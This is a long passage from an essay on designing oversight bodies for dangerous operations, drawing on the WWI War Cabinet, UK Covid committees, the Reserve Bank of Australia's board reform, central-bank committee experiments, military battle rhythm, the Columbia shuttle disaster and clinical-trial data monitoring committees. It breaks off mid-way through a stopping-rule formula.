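Britain had the opposite problem in the First World War, when far too many decisions reached the senior council. In December 1916 David Lloyd George's new government replaced a Cabinet of 24 with a War Cabinet of about six, so that a few people could concentrate on the war. Eighteen months later Viscount Midleton complained in the House of Lords that the six were also deciding nearly everything else (Hansard, *HL Deb 19 June 1918 vol 30 cc239-88*, 1918). He said that while the situation in France was critical, they had considered whether horse racing should continue and how many barrels of beer to brew, and on another important day, whether dog biscuits could contain meal.

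Midleton was arguing for a change and admitted to guessing at some of the agenda, but he knew one of his examples first-hand. After a fire at Charterhouse, a school where he was a governor, 80 boys had nowhere to sleep. No department could approve building work that cost more than £5,000, and the new roof exceeded the limit by £2,000 or £3,000, so the decision went to the War Cabinet. A spending limit is easy to apply, but it sends minor questions to the senior council when they involve expensive materials. It also would not have sent the flying-bomb plan there, since false reports cost almost nothing.

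Midleton wanted a separate Home Cabinet for domestic business. He warned that there was no "half-way house", because a War Cabinet that still decided everything would be as busy as before. Lord Lansdowne asked whether the two bodies would keep each other informed and whether the whole ministry would ever meet.

By then Lloyd George had found a different way to make time for the war. *The German Advance Halted* (2012) describes the X Committee as his device for planning strategy, and dates its first meeting to 15 May 1918. It consisted of Lloyd George, Lord Milner, who was secretary for war, and General Sir Henry Wilson, the head of the army, with a secretary. It sometimes met once or twice a day, and it stopped meeting that November. The archive entry for the *Minutes of ‘X’ meetings* lists the Western Front, American troops, Japan's intervention in Russia and plans for 1919 among the subjects.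 Leo Amery, who did much of the secretarial work, later wrote that the committee "really ran the war" that spring and summer.

The X Committee could manage without a rule for referring matters upward because the prime minister, Lloyd George, sat on both bodies and could decide what the War Cabinet needed to see. This is quick, but it leaves the other members of the senior council dependent on one person. At the committee's first meeting, Milner implied that Lloyd George should correct figures he had given in a parliamentary debate about the army's strength. The committee was poorly placed to settle this because it had only three members and Lloyd George was its chair.

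### Strategy and operations in the pandemic

The British government tried a more formal division during the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 it set up four groups of ministers, each responsible for part of the response. At the end of May it replaced them with two Cabinet committees. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, chaired Covid-S, which dealt with strategy. Michael Gove, the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, usually chaired Covid-O, which dealt with operations.

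In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, its chair, Baroness Hallett, summed up the pandemic response as "too little, too late", but she was judging the response as a whole, not these two committees. The inquiry's *Core UK decision-making and political governance* recommends much the same split for the next pandemic. A strategy group would decide on major interventions, such as entering and leaving lockdown, and an operational group would decide how to carry them out. It also recommends that the plan outline each group's procedures and expressly provide for the full Cabinet to take part, presumably so that the two groups don't replace it.

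In its response, the UK Government (2026) pointed to its crisis manual, the Amber Book, which since April 2025 has recommended a strategy committee and an operations committee by default. The prime minister will still choose the structure, on the Cabinet Secretary's advice. Some freedom makes sense because nobody knows what the next emergency will look like, but it also allows a prime minister in a hurry to change which committee decides what.

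"Strategy" and "operations" are also vague words. The flying-bomb plan was one of the gravest choices of the year, though it looked like an operational detail about which explosions the agents should mention. The inquiry's proposal is stronger where it names particular decisions, such as lockdowns. The inquiry also wanted each decision-making group to include a minister responsible for representing vulnerable people. The government promised only to engage the Minister for Women and Equalities in decisions. A representative of vulnerable people would have been useful in 1944, when the people with most to lose lived in south-east London.

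The inquiry also found that Matt Hancock, the health secretary, gave the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office a false impression of how well the health department could cope, and that the department's top civil servant did not correct it (Markson, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*). A rule for referring problems to the senior council does little good if the people who would have to report them assure everyone that they can manage. The council needs some other source of information, such as its own secretariat.

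None of these cases has a control group, so they can't prove that a particular division of decisions caused a good or bad result. Masterman attributed much of the Twenty Committee's success to extraordinary good fortune, and Andrew calls the codebreakers' support indispensable. Masterman also thought that too much caution had wasted opportunities, so a bolder committee might have done better, or might have lost the agents. The pandemic comes closest to a comparison, because the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland faced it at the same time. Hallett, in *Module 2 Report*, welcomed the chance to compare their choices, but the four also differed in their powers, populations and politics. The cases are more useful for finding gaps in a draft charter than for choosing between designs.

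### Writing the rule

A charter for a committee that approves dangerous operations could draw the boundary like this:

1. The committee decides every case that falls under a policy the senior council has approved.
2. It refers a case upward if the case is the first of its kind, if it would shift a risk of death or serious injury onto people who have not agreed to it, or if it needs authority that no member holds.
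3. Any member can also send a case up by objecting in writing.
4. If people disagree about whether a case must go up, the senior council's secretary decides within a day, and sends it up if in doubt.
5. Every referral says what will happen while the council considers it, and when the council must answer.

The second clause would have sent the flying-bomb plan to the War Cabinet, but not the decision about the school roof. It relies on somebody recognising what a proposal would do, so it helps to go through likely emergencies with the council before they happen.

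The third clause resembles the objection rule in the US National Security Council. It protects a member who is alone in seeing a danger, but it also lets a stubborn member send the council too many cases. If a council meets for 48 hours a year and spends 45 minutes on each referral, 10 referrals from a committee's 100 annual cases take seven and a half hours, about a sixth of the council's time. Forty take 30 hours, leaving 18 for everything else. If referrals climb towards that level, the council should set a policy for the most common kinds of case, as the W Board did with sabotage.

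The council's secretary is well placed to settle disputes about whether a case belongs to the council or the committee, because the secretary has less of a stake in the answer than the committee's chair, who may want to keep interesting cases. A mistake by the secretary in a doubtful case would take up an hour of the council's time. The chair is still a better choice than the people who propose operations. They should not settle these disputes, because they can keep a case from the council by calling it routine, as the CIA's director could with covert projects in the 1950s.

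The fifth clause sets a default rule for the waiting period. For most dangerous operations the safe default is to wait, but the double agents could not fall silent for two months without making the Germans suspicious. The W Board could have asked ministers for a temporary instruction in the first week, perhaps to keep the reports vague about places, and taken longer over the final decision.

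## Choosing the members, their hours and their staff

A charter can assign the right decisions to a committee whose members have too little time or knowledge to make them. Central banks are a good place to study this problem, because most set interest rates by committee and face much the same decision. *Committees Versus Individuals* (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2005) cites a survey in which 79 of 88 central banks set rates by committee in some form. A higher rate tends to lower inflation and raise unemployment, but only after a delay, so the committee must decide again before it has seen the full effect of its last decision.

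The members of central bank committees that set interest rates vary in background and hours. Inside members, such as the governor, work full time at the bank. Outside members come from universities, companies or other parts of public life, and may work from one day a month to three days a week. A committee can reverse a rate rise at its next meeting, but a rocket launch can't be reversed, so a design that is good enough for setting interest rates may still be too weak for dangerous operations.

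### How much time outside members give

In 2022 the Australian government commissioned the Review of the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), the country's central bank. The review's report, *An RBA fit for the future* (2023), compared the bank's board with committees elsewhere and proposed a replacement.

| | Reserve Bank Board, until 2025 | Specialist board proposed in 2023 | Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee |
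|---|---|---|---|
| Outside members' time | A day or two a month | About a day a week | About three days a week |
| Contact with staff | Little below assistant governor | Staff briefings, direct access and a secretariat | The same staff briefings as inside members |
| Finance ministry official | Votes | Votes, but not on the minister's orders | Attends without voting |
| Public statement approved by | The governor | The whole board | The whole committee |
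| Published votes | None | Totals without names | Each member's, by name |

The US Federal Open Market Committee and Sweden's Riksbank also publish votes by name. Terms for outside members in Sweden, Norway and the United Kingdom range from three to six years. Most comparable central banks hold eight rate meetings a year. New Zealand's fairly new committee holds several discussions with staff before each decision and eight full days of meetings before every second one.

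The old Australian board met 11 times a year, and its outside members worked a day or two a month, so each had between one and two days per decision, including the meeting itself. Under the proposal, they would work a day a week and make eight decisions a year, which gives about six days per decision. The reviewers proposed fewer meetings mainly to allow this extra time, but also because staff needed longer to prepare and argue about their analysis. Many financial market participants preferred monthly meetings because the bank could respond faster to news. The reviewers replied that the board could always call an extra meeting in a crisis.

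### Why Australia wanted a specialist board

Australia's Reserve Bank Board had nine members: the governor, the deputy governor, the head of the Treasury (the finance ministry) and six outsiders from business, universities, public policy and the non-profit sector. Meetings lasted a little under four hours, and members received the papers on the Friday before a Tuesday meeting. The board had not voted against a recommendation from the bank's executives in at least a decade. Some members saw their role as giving an informed second opinion, or as a "pub test" of how the public might understand a decision.

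The board's lack of information is more worrying than its constant agreement, which may simply reflect good advice. When inflation was below target between 2016 and 2019, the board's papers described the economy at length but generally left out alternative policies and their costs. In November 2020 the board approved a large programme of bond purchases without receiving, or asking for, a detailed analysis of its costs and financial risks. The bank had also promised to hold the interest rate on certain government bonds near a target. Executives extended that promise in September 2020 and stopped defending the target in October 2021, both times without consulting the board. Between those decisions, senior staff discussed ways of ending the promise, but the board did not hear about them.

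The reviewers concluded that the board was in effect an advisory body, although the law made it the decision-maker. They blamed its members' limited time, information and expertise. The outside members were distinguished, but as a group they knew less economics than their counterparts at the Bank of England or the Federal Reserve. Members who understood the financial system better might have questioned the design of the bond programmes.

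Defenders of the generalist board told the inquiry that business leaders are used to judging under uncertainty and bring fresh news of the economy. They also valued challenge from non-economists. The reviewers partly agreed and kept room for business people, as long as each member could form an independent view. But they pointed out that the bank's staff already gather news from companies through regular interviews. I find the reply on news convincing, but the reply on non-expert challenge is weaker, because specialists trained in the same way can make the same mistakes.

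The proposed board would decide only on interest rates and the stability of the financial system, while a separate Governance Board oversaw the running of the bank. Two governance experts who advised the inquiry wanted an outside member to chair the rate-setting board, because the chair sets the agenda and so shapes the discussion. The reviewers preferred the governor, who knows the subject best and has to explain decisions to the press.

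They also kept the head of the Treasury as a voting member, which is unusual and which some people saw as a threat to the bank's independence. Their main reason was that the Treasury has its own economists and forecasts, so its head can challenge the bank's executives on equal terms. To protect that independence, the law would bar the minister from telling the head of the Treasury how to vote. The head of the Treasury would also stay out of the bank's internal staff discussions, to keep the two sets of forecasts separate.

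### The new board since March 2025

The government adopted much of the plan, and the Monetary Policy Board took over in March 2025. The RBA's *Monetary Policy Board Charter* (2025) covers financial stability as well as monetary policy, but not payments systems, which have their own board. Like the old board, the new one has three official and six outside members. The Australian Government's *Reserve Bank (Monetary Policy Board Members) Appointments (No. 1) 2024* (2024) made the outside members part-time and staggered their terms, with four running for 12, 18, 24 and 42 months. One outside member, the economist Ian Harper, had sat on the old board since 2016 and stayed until August 2026.

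The Australian Treasury's *RBA Statement on the Conduct of Monetary Policy and Statement of Expectations* (2025) completed the reforms that July by providing for publishing votes without names. Capital Brief reported that members must also give a speech or take part in a public engagement at least once a year. The old code of conduct barred outside members from speaking publicly about monetary policy.

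The first published vote, on 8 July 2025, was six to three for holding the rate at 3.85%. The governor, Michele Bullock, described the split as a disagreement about timing, according to The Adviser's *RBA voting split 'not about direction but timing' says RBA governor* (2025). Head Topics' *RBA raises cash rate to 4.85 per cent, highest since 2008* (2026) gives the May 2026 vote as eight to one. On 3 November 2026 the board again split six to three, this time over raising the rate to 4.85%, the fifth rise of the year. The Straits Times' *Australian central bank chief signals pause after split decision* (2026) reported that the three dissenters had put more weight on the risks to growth. Tchetchenian's *RBA board members concerned economy on precipice of 'sharper' downturn* (2026) reported that they feared the economy could be close to a sharper downturn.

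Members now disagree on the record, as the reviewers wanted. But the old board published no votes, so nobody can tell how much more members disagree than before. The vote totals also don't identify the dissenters, so they don't show whether the outsiders are challenging the bank's executives. Inflation in late 2026 is a poor test of the board's design because, although it was above the bank's 2–3% target, an energy shock was pushing up prices in several countries.

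Some critics thought the reform too timid. Michael West Media's *Transparency boost* noted that anonymous votes reveal little when most decisions are unanimous. It also quoted Peter Tulip, a former researcher at the bank, who said that many board members could not articulate a coherent position on monetary policy. He said this in 2025, when the new board had barely started. Later split votes somewhat weaken the objection about unanimity.

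### Experiments on groups and individuals

Alan Blinder served as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve and came away thinking that committees were slow and inclined to compromise. Blinder and Morgan (2005), in *Are Two Heads Better than One?*, tested this on students at Princeton University. An earlier version of the paper, Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, describes the design. In each of 20 sessions, five students steered a simulated economy through 20 "quarters" by choosing an interest rate. At a random point in the first ten quarters, a hidden shock pushed the economy off course. If the players did nothing, inflation drifted further and further from its target. Their score for each quarter was:

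score = 100 − 10 × |unemployment − 5| − 10 × |inflation − 2|

Unemployment of 5.8% and inflation of 3%, for example, scored 82. Each change in the interest rate took off another 10 points. The students played 20 rounds alone and 20 as a group, 10 by majority rule and 10 by unanimity.

Groups averaged 88.3 points and individuals 85.3. To Blinder's surprise, groups were no slower. They changed the rate an average of 2.30 quarters after the shock, against 2.45 for individuals, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures measure how much data the players waited for, though groups may well have spent more minutes talking. The voting rule made no real difference. In a companion experiment, students guessed which colour most of the balls in an electronic urn were. Once three or four members agreed, the last one or two nearly always went along.

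Lombardelli and colleagues, who worked at the Bank of England, ran a similar game with 170 students at the London School of Economics. They formed 34 committees of five, and a computer set the rate at the median of the five votes. Committees averaged 68 points, against 41 for individuals. Part of the gain came from the median, which cancels out a minority of bad players. The researchers attributed much of the rest to members learning from one another's votes. When the students went back to playing alone, their average fell to 51, so practice alone does not explain the committees' higher scores.

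Committees that could discuss their votes scored 67 and silent ones scored 69, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier trials with Bank of England staff had given a different result, and the researchers expected discussion to be valuable in real policymaking, where the problem is far more complex.

Blinder and Morgan's *Leadership in Groups* (2008) then compared groups of four with groups of eight, using 252 students at the University of California, Berkeley. Groups again beat individuals, by 86.6 points to 81.1. Groups of eight scored 2.3 points more than groups of four, but the gap fell to 1.3 points after an adjustment for the members' ability. After a further adjustment for the best player's skill, it was about one point and no longer statistically significant. The larger groups' small advantage seems to have come from changing the rate less often. Giving a group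 a leader, chosen for the highest score in solo play, made no measurable difference.

Doubling a committee from four members to eight also doubles the hours it uses, which is a lot of time for a gain of a point or two. Real rate-setting committees have between three and 21 members, with an average of about seven. For a new body, the range of knowledge it needs and the risk of losing its quorum are probably better guides to size than these scores. The Berkeley groups also stopped gaining from their members' ability once the average solo score passed about 80, only slightly above the overall average of 77.4. A committee may therefore need competent members more than brilliant ones, but it would be rash to rely on one simple game.

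The experiments are fairly good evidence for giving a recurring technical judgement to a small group instead of one person, since three separate sets of students produced the same basic result. The experiments are much less useful for choosing between full-time and part-time members, because everyone in a group had the same information and put in the same hours. The students were also strangers with no careers to protect, and they all had the same goal, whereas members of a body that approves dangerous operations may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The students saw a score after every quarter, but such a body may wait years for an accident and may never find out whether a refusal was necessary.

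### The objection to full-time insiders

A full-time member has time to understand the work but depends on one institution for pay, colleagues and information. After some years, the member may share the institution's assumptions and find it risky to disagree with its head. Many RBA staff told the inquiry they saw incentives to express views that matched their managers'. Board members who work at the bank rely on those same staff for advice, so a mistaken view can reach the board without anyone having seriously challenged it.

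A strong chair makes this worse. Blinder and Morgan describe Alan Greenspan as coming close to dictating the decisions of the Federal Reserve's committee when he was chairman. They also cite an estimate that the views of Arthur Burns, an earlier chairman, carried about as much weight as all the other members' views combined. At the Bank of England, by contrast, Mervyn King let himself be outvoted as governor, partly to show that the committee really decided by majority.

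But outsiders can be just as compliant. Two-thirds of the old Australian board came from outside the bank, and it still went a decade without voting against the executives. Its members were free to disagree, but they seldom knew enough to do so confidently. An organisation that replaces full-time insiders with eminent people who visit once a month is therefore likely to end up with a different kind of deference. A mixed body looks more promising, provided the outsiders have enough time to check what the insiders tell them.

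Outside members have other jobs, which can create conflicts of interest and leave them too little time for the body's work, as happens with overstretched company directors. The reviewers found no recent evidence of such conflicts at the RBA, but still wanted tighter limits on members' financial dealings. The more days a week the work takes, the fewer people with good jobs elsewhere can accept it. A body that requires three days a week may have to choose mainly among academics, consultants and retirees.

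Fixed terms reduce a member's need to please whoever controls reappointment. The Australian proposal was a single five-year term, extendable by at most one year. Five years gives members time to learn the work, and it is longer than one term of an Australian government, so no government could replace the whole board at once. Staggered end dates keep some experienced members on the board as new ones join. But the body loses good members when their terms end and has to keep weak ones for years. A fixed term also does little to make an insider independent if they expect to return to a job under the same chief executive.

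Individual votes make it harder for members to hide behind a consensus. The reviewers heard that publishing names could discourage frank discussion, expose members to lobbying and make it awkward for them to change their minds. They knew of no evidence of these problems in countries that publish names, yet they recommended anonymous totals. That seems overcautious for decisions on interest rates. A body that handles secret or dangerous work may have good reason to keep names from the public, but it can still record each vote and the reasons for any dissent, and give the record to the senior council.

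Outside members also need their own analysts. If the people proposing an operation write all the papers, members can question only what those people chose to include. The reviewers wanted a secretariat within the RBA that reported directly to the outside members and helped them develop their own views. They also wanted those members to be able to ask any of the bank's staff technical questions, and to attend briefings where they would hear junior staff disagree with the executives. Such access takes up staff time, so the reviewers asked the outside members to be disciplined in their demands.

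## Setting the calendar, the agenda and the flow of information

Capable members with plenty of time can still miss a danger if their body does not meet that week, or if the people who know about the danger cannot get it onto the agenda. Military headquarters have long worked on this problem because a commander's decisions depend on analysis from many parts of a large staff. NASA had sensible rules for its meetings, but its managers did not follow them during the space shuttle Columbia's last flight in 2003.

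### The battle rhythm

US joint doctrine, the guidance that the American armed services share, calls a headquarters' regular cycle of meetings its battle rhythm. The Joint Staff's *Joint Headquarters Organization, Staff Integration, and Battle Rhythm* (2019) collects what military trainers observed at many headquarters. The staff of a headquarters work in directorates, such as intelligence, logistics and plans, and each directorate tends to keep its knowledge to itself. The meetings bring people from several directorates together around one decision. They use five main kinds of group:

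- A board makes decisions or gives guidance. The commander chairs some boards and delegates others to a senior officer.
- A working group consists of specialists from several directorates. They analyse a continuing subject, such as targeting, and make recommendations.
- A planning team works on a single problem and then dissolves.
- A center is permanent and has its own staff and room. The operations center, for example, follows current events and usually plans three or four days ahead.
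- A cell is a small group built around one process or skill, normally inside a larger part of the headquarters.

Staff design the cycle backwards from the decisions the commander has to make. They plan boards to make those decisions, then work out which groups must report to each board first. They put the meetings on a calendar last, around fixed commitments such as conferences with higher headquarters. Where staff neglected this sequence, the trainers saw some working groups meet after the board that needed their results. Other headquarters expected their few lawyers and political advisers to be in two meetings at once. The trainers also recommend "white space", time every day with no scheduled meetings, because people who go from one meeting to the next don't read the papers.

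Meetings multiply easily, so many headquarters require a charter for each one. Officers call the charter a seven-minute drill, after a chief of staff who gave them seven minutes to explain why a meeting should exist. It covers the meeting's purpose, chair, members, inputs, outputs and place in the sequence of meetings. The chief of staff normally approves it, and a meeting that produces only general awareness may be left off the calendar. A headquarters may use only 30 or 40 charters at a time but keep more than 100 approved, so that it can start a group quickly when it needs one.

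The Joint Staff trainers often saw commands hold poor meetings because nobody followed their well-established charters. The trainers' advice is based on observation, not on tests comparing one calendar with another.

### From working group to decision

A joint targeting board decides what a force drawn from several services will attack, and in what order. Its seven-minute drill might look like this:

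| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Approve the targets for the next planning period and rank them |
| Chair | Deputy commander, with a named substitute |
| Members | Heads of operations, intelligence and plans, a representative of each service, a lawyer |
| Inputs | Draft list from the targeting working group, legal advice, estimates of civilian harm, results of earlier attacks |
| Outputs | Approved list, and reasons for each target refused or sent back |
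| Place in the sequence | After the targeting working group, before planners write the orders |

Suppose intelligence analysts propose a bridge as a target on Monday morning. That afternoon the working group checks what the bridge carries, who lives nearby and whether an attack would be lawful. It puts the bridge twelfth on a draft list of 40 targets and notes that the army's representative objects because the army may need to cross it. The board gets the list on Tuesday with the objection attached, and the deputy commander takes the bridge off the list for a week. Planners write orders for the other 39 targets on Wednesday. The working group later receives the results of those attacks and uses them for its next list.

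A fixed meeting calendar is too slow for a target that will move within the hour. The U.S. Army has observed that units limit themselves by sticking rigidly to the prescribed calendar. One remedy it describes is a target refinement board, where a deputy commanding general has delegated authority to make quick changes within the established process. A body that approves dangerous operations could similarly name a member who may rule on urgent cases between meetings and must report each ruling at the next one.

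### Columbia's last flight

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003 with seven astronauts aboard. About 82 seconds later, a large piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing the crew.

The Mission Management Team was responsible for handling problems during Columbia's last flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), shuttle rules required the team to meet every day. It met five times in 16 days, on 17, 21, 24, 27 and 31 January. Managers had decided over the years that they did not need daily meetings, although nobody had changed the rule. The first gap fell on a holiday weekend, while Boeing engineers were making their first estimates of the damage.

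At the investigators' request, NASA later studied whether another shuttle, Atlantis, could have rescued Columbia's crew. Columbia could have stayed in orbit until 15 February, and ground crews working around the clock could have had Atlantis ready by 10 February. NASA judged the rescue "challenging but feasible", although nearly everything would have had to go right and Atlantis would have faced the same risk from foam. Managers would also have had to establish that the damage was potentially catastrophic before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January. They had met only twice by then. At the second meeting, on 21 January, they discussed the foam after the shuttle's excess landing weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera.

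The team's chair, Linda Ham, also had a senior role in the next launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that most of her questions about the foam were about how it would affect that flight, which NASA would have had to delay if the foam was a serious problem. A second job can distract a member even if they attend every meeting.

### Three requests for pictures

The analysts who spotted the strike on 17 January had no clear view of the wing, so the head of their group asked a shuttle manager to obtain pictures of it in orbit. The Debris Assessment Team, the engineers studying the damage, made two more requests on 21 January. One went by telephone through a contractor's manager, and the team's co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed the other to the engineering department at Johnson Space Center. None of the three requests went through the Mission Management Team, which was the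 official route, but two managers contacted the Defense Department, and it began looking for suitable equipment.

When Ham learned of this on 22 January, she asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. They said no, and NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the debris team, and later said she had not known its members wanted pictures. She also worried that turning the shuttle for the pictures would interrupt experiments, and notes from the time record her saying nothing could be done about any damage. Managers doubted the pictures would be sharp enough, but nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could photograph.

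The debris team took the cancellation as a final answer to its own request, although managers had been reacting partly to the earlier request. One of the team's co-chairs had heard that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need", but most members could not tell investigators what the term meant. Rocha wrote an email saying the decision was "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his managers.

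### The reversed burden of proof

Engineers had to show that Columbia's wing was dangerously damaged before they could get the pictures that could have shown whether it was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said that an organisation with dangerous operations should do the reverse and require the people who want to proceed to show that doing so is safe.

Without pictures, the engineers relied on Crater, a computer model that NASA had tested only on debris of up to three cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's protective tiles, but the engineers thought the model overstated damage and discounted the result. On 24 January they briefed the Mission Evaluation Room, which provided engineering support for the flight. The briefing lasted 40 minutes, and the room was so full that people stood in the hallway. The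 engineers stressed the uncertainties, but concluded that their analysis did not show a threat to the flight.

An hour later the manager of that room gave the Mission Management Team a summary of about three minutes, without the engineers' charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", and nobody asked a technical question. Earlier in the meeting, another official had reported telling the astronauts there were no concerns. The official minutes contained nothing about the foam.

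More meetings alone might not have saved the crew. The debris team's conclusion was reassuring, and its briefing focused on the tiles rather than the carbon panels at the front of the wing, where the fatal damage was. Managers could well have made the same decision after hearing the full 40-minute briefing. Pictures would have tested a belief that engineers and managers had come to share, and many engineers still wanted them after the briefing.

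NASA also could not have proved any shuttle flight safe in a strict sense. It had granted waivers for 3,233 items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. If every doubt had been enough to stop a flight, the shuttle would never have flown. A more practical rule is to make anyone who refuses a check that takes little time or effort justify the refusal. Photographing the wing would have taken some experiment time and some of the military's attention, which was very little to give up compared with seven lives.

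### What NASA changed

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended exercises in which the Mission Management Team would face a possible loss of the shuttle or crew and have to work with specialists across NASA and its contractors. It also recommended that NASA photograph every shuttle in orbit and inspect the heat shield early in every mission, which meant that engineers would no longer have to argue for these checks.

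After shuttle flights resumed in July 2005, crews inspected the wings with sensors on a long boom, and astronauts on the International Space Station photographed the underside of each arriving shuttle. The Mission Management Team trained with simulated emergencies and met daily during flights.

NASA also created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. Its core of full-time staff brings in specialists from elsewhere, and the projects it examines do not fund it. Before the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme had paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it. NASA's *Technical Update* (2023) describes the centre's job as independent testing, analysis and assessment of high-risk projects. The centre has a representative at each NASA field centre, so a worried engineer can approach somebody outside the project. It was still carrying out assessments in the 2025 financial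 year, according to NASA's *2025 NESC Technical Update* (2025).

The centre gives advice but does not approve launches, so it is closer to a shared technical staff than to a standing decision body. It could have helped the debris team by running its own tests or finding people who knew Crater's limits, but a manager could still have turned down the request for pictures.

The shuttle flew 22 more times without another fatal accident before it retired in 2011, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three. The main argument for the reforms is that they address failures the investigators found.

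The official label given to an event or a team can determine who has to act, so it should follow automatically from what has happened, such as a loss of control. In *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, SpaceQ reported the findings of NASA's safety panel on a flight of Boeing's crew capsule that lost five thrusters and, for a time, control. NASA did not declare a mishap or a serious close call, and the panel found that this left NASA and Boeing staff confused about who had authority to decide. Something similar happened in 2003, when NASA's procedures called for a "Tiger Team" with defined duties, but managers never gave the debris engineers that status, so no manager was responsible for their work.

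### Rules for a new body

The charter should set a regular meeting schedule and make meetings hard to cancel. The chair needs a named substitute, and only the senior council should be able to suspend the schedule, in writing. A meeting with no business can end after five minutes. The Twenty Committee met weekly for more than four years. Regular meetings also save a junior engineer from having to persuade busy people that a problem deserves a special meeting. During an operation that could go wrong within days, the body should meet daily, including at weekends.

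Any specialist should also be able to send the secretariat a one-page concern without a manager's approval. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the most compelling reason for the poor communication was the debris team's lack of connection to the managers. The person who did the analysis should present it, and the body should send a written answer, with reasons, to the person who asked. Such an answer would have told Rocha's team whether managers had refused its request or somebody else's. The secretariat can sort concerns by urgency, since some will be trivial, but it should not be able to discard them.

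Papers should reach members with any dissent attached, in the dissenters' own words. The investigators admired Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, for insisting on hearing minority opinions. When there are none, its leaders take responsibility for examining the matter thoroughly and critically themselves. Naval Reactors also uses written technical reports where NASA often relied on slides. Members can read a page of dissent quickly, and they still have it if somebody cuts the presentation to three minutes. Members of the debris team told investigators that they had feared ridicule for raising contrary views, so the charter should also let people send a dissent to the secretary in confidence.

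The last rule is to keep a log of what did not reach the body. Whenever somebody withdraws, refuses or postpones a request or concern, the secretariat records who raised it, who stopped it and why. It also records incidents that reached the body late, which has also happened at OpenAI. Members receive the log before each meeting, and any member can put an entry on the agenda. At half a minute each, 20 entries take ten minutes to read.

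For Columbia, such a log would have listed three requests for pictures from different people by the evening of 21 January, the day before NASA cancelled them. It would have missed Rocha's concern, because he never sent his email. To find concerns like his, the secretariat has to call the people doing the work and ask what they would check if they could.

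## Giving the body the power to stop an operation

A body that learns of a danger in time still needs the authority to act on it. Its charter has to state how much authority it has over an operation, what happens if it decides late or not at all, and who can overrule it.

### The ladder of authority

Authority over somebody else's operation comes in roughly five strengths, from weakest to strongest:

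| Rung | If the body does not decide in time | Who can override an objection | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | The operation goes ahead | Whoever runs it, without giving reasons | NASA Engineering and Safety Center |
| Require an answer | It goes ahead | Whoever runs it, with written reasons | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board |
| Delay | It waits for a fixed period, then goes ahead | Nobody needs to, because the delay runs out | Britain's House of Lords, which can hold up most bills for about a year |
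| Veto | It goes ahead | A named higher authority | The US president, whom two-thirds of both houses of Congress can overrule |
| Approve in advance | It waits | An appeal body, or an official under an emergency rule | The US court that authorises surveillance of suspected spies |

Only the last three rungs give the body the power to stop an operation. The value of a delay depends on the operation. An operator with a patient investor can wait until the delay ends, while a spacecraft delayed by a month may miss its launch window. OpenAI has given its Safety and Security Committee the power to delay a model's release.

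A veto and a power of advance approval differ most when the body is overloaded or short of members. Suppose a body receives 100 cases a year and reaches only 80 of them in time. The other 20 go ahead unexamined if the body has a veto, but have to wait if they need its advance approval. The people running the delayed operations will then press the body to approve them with little scrutiny.

Advance approval is best kept for operations that cannot be undone, and it needs a deadline. If the body has not decided by then, the senior council decides. Without a deadline, the easiest way to block a proposal would be to keep it off the agenda.

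### The committee that sees the results

In clinical trials, committees on the bottom rung have a great deal of practical influence. In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new drug and who is getting a placebo. The sponsor, usually the company or agency paying for the trial, doesn't know either. This blinding keeps their hopes from biasing the results, but it also means the drug could be killing people without any of them noticing.

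A data monitoring committee is a small group of outside experts, mostly doctors and statisticians, and is often the only group that can see a clinical trial's unblinded results while the trial is running, as Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* explains. The sponsor sets up the committee, whose main job is to recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024).

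The committee and sponsor normally agree on a charter before anyone looks at results. It covers membership, conflicts of interest, the dates of the reviews, the contents of each report and the statistical limits for stopping. A statistician independent of the sponsor's trial team unblinds the treatment assignments and prepares tables comparing the groups.

Meetings usually have two parts. The sponsor's staff and the trial's leaders attend an open session on matters such as recruitment and missing data, where they see results only for all patients combined. They then leave, and the committee and the independent statistician review the comparison between treatment groups in a closed session. Afterwards the sponsor typically gets a single line recommending that the trial continue as planned. The minutes of the closed session stay sealed until the trial is over, because even a hint about the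 results could change how doctors treat patients.

US rules require a data monitoring committee for only one class of study, emergency research on patients who cannot consent, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The FDA, the US drug regulator, makes non-binding recommendations in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which was still a draft in July 2026 and is meant to replace guidance from 2006.

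A sponsor can legally reject the committee's advice, but it must then either overrule the only people who have seen the evidence or damage the trial by looking at the evidence too. If the sponsor continues the trial and patients die, regulators and lawyers will find the committee's recommendation in the files. The FDA can also halt a trial itself.

The committee's influence therefore comes largely from having information that the sponsor lacks. Most committees inside companies, however, learn about an operation from the people running it. Copying the data monitoring committee's advisory status without its independent access to data would produce a much weaker body.

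### A stopping rule with numbers

Monitoring committees have to tell real harm from bad luck. Imagine a trial with two groups of equal size that will end after 500 deaths, with a review after every 100. If *a* patients have died in one group and *b* in the other, a simple test statistic is:

z = (a − b) ÷ √(a + b)

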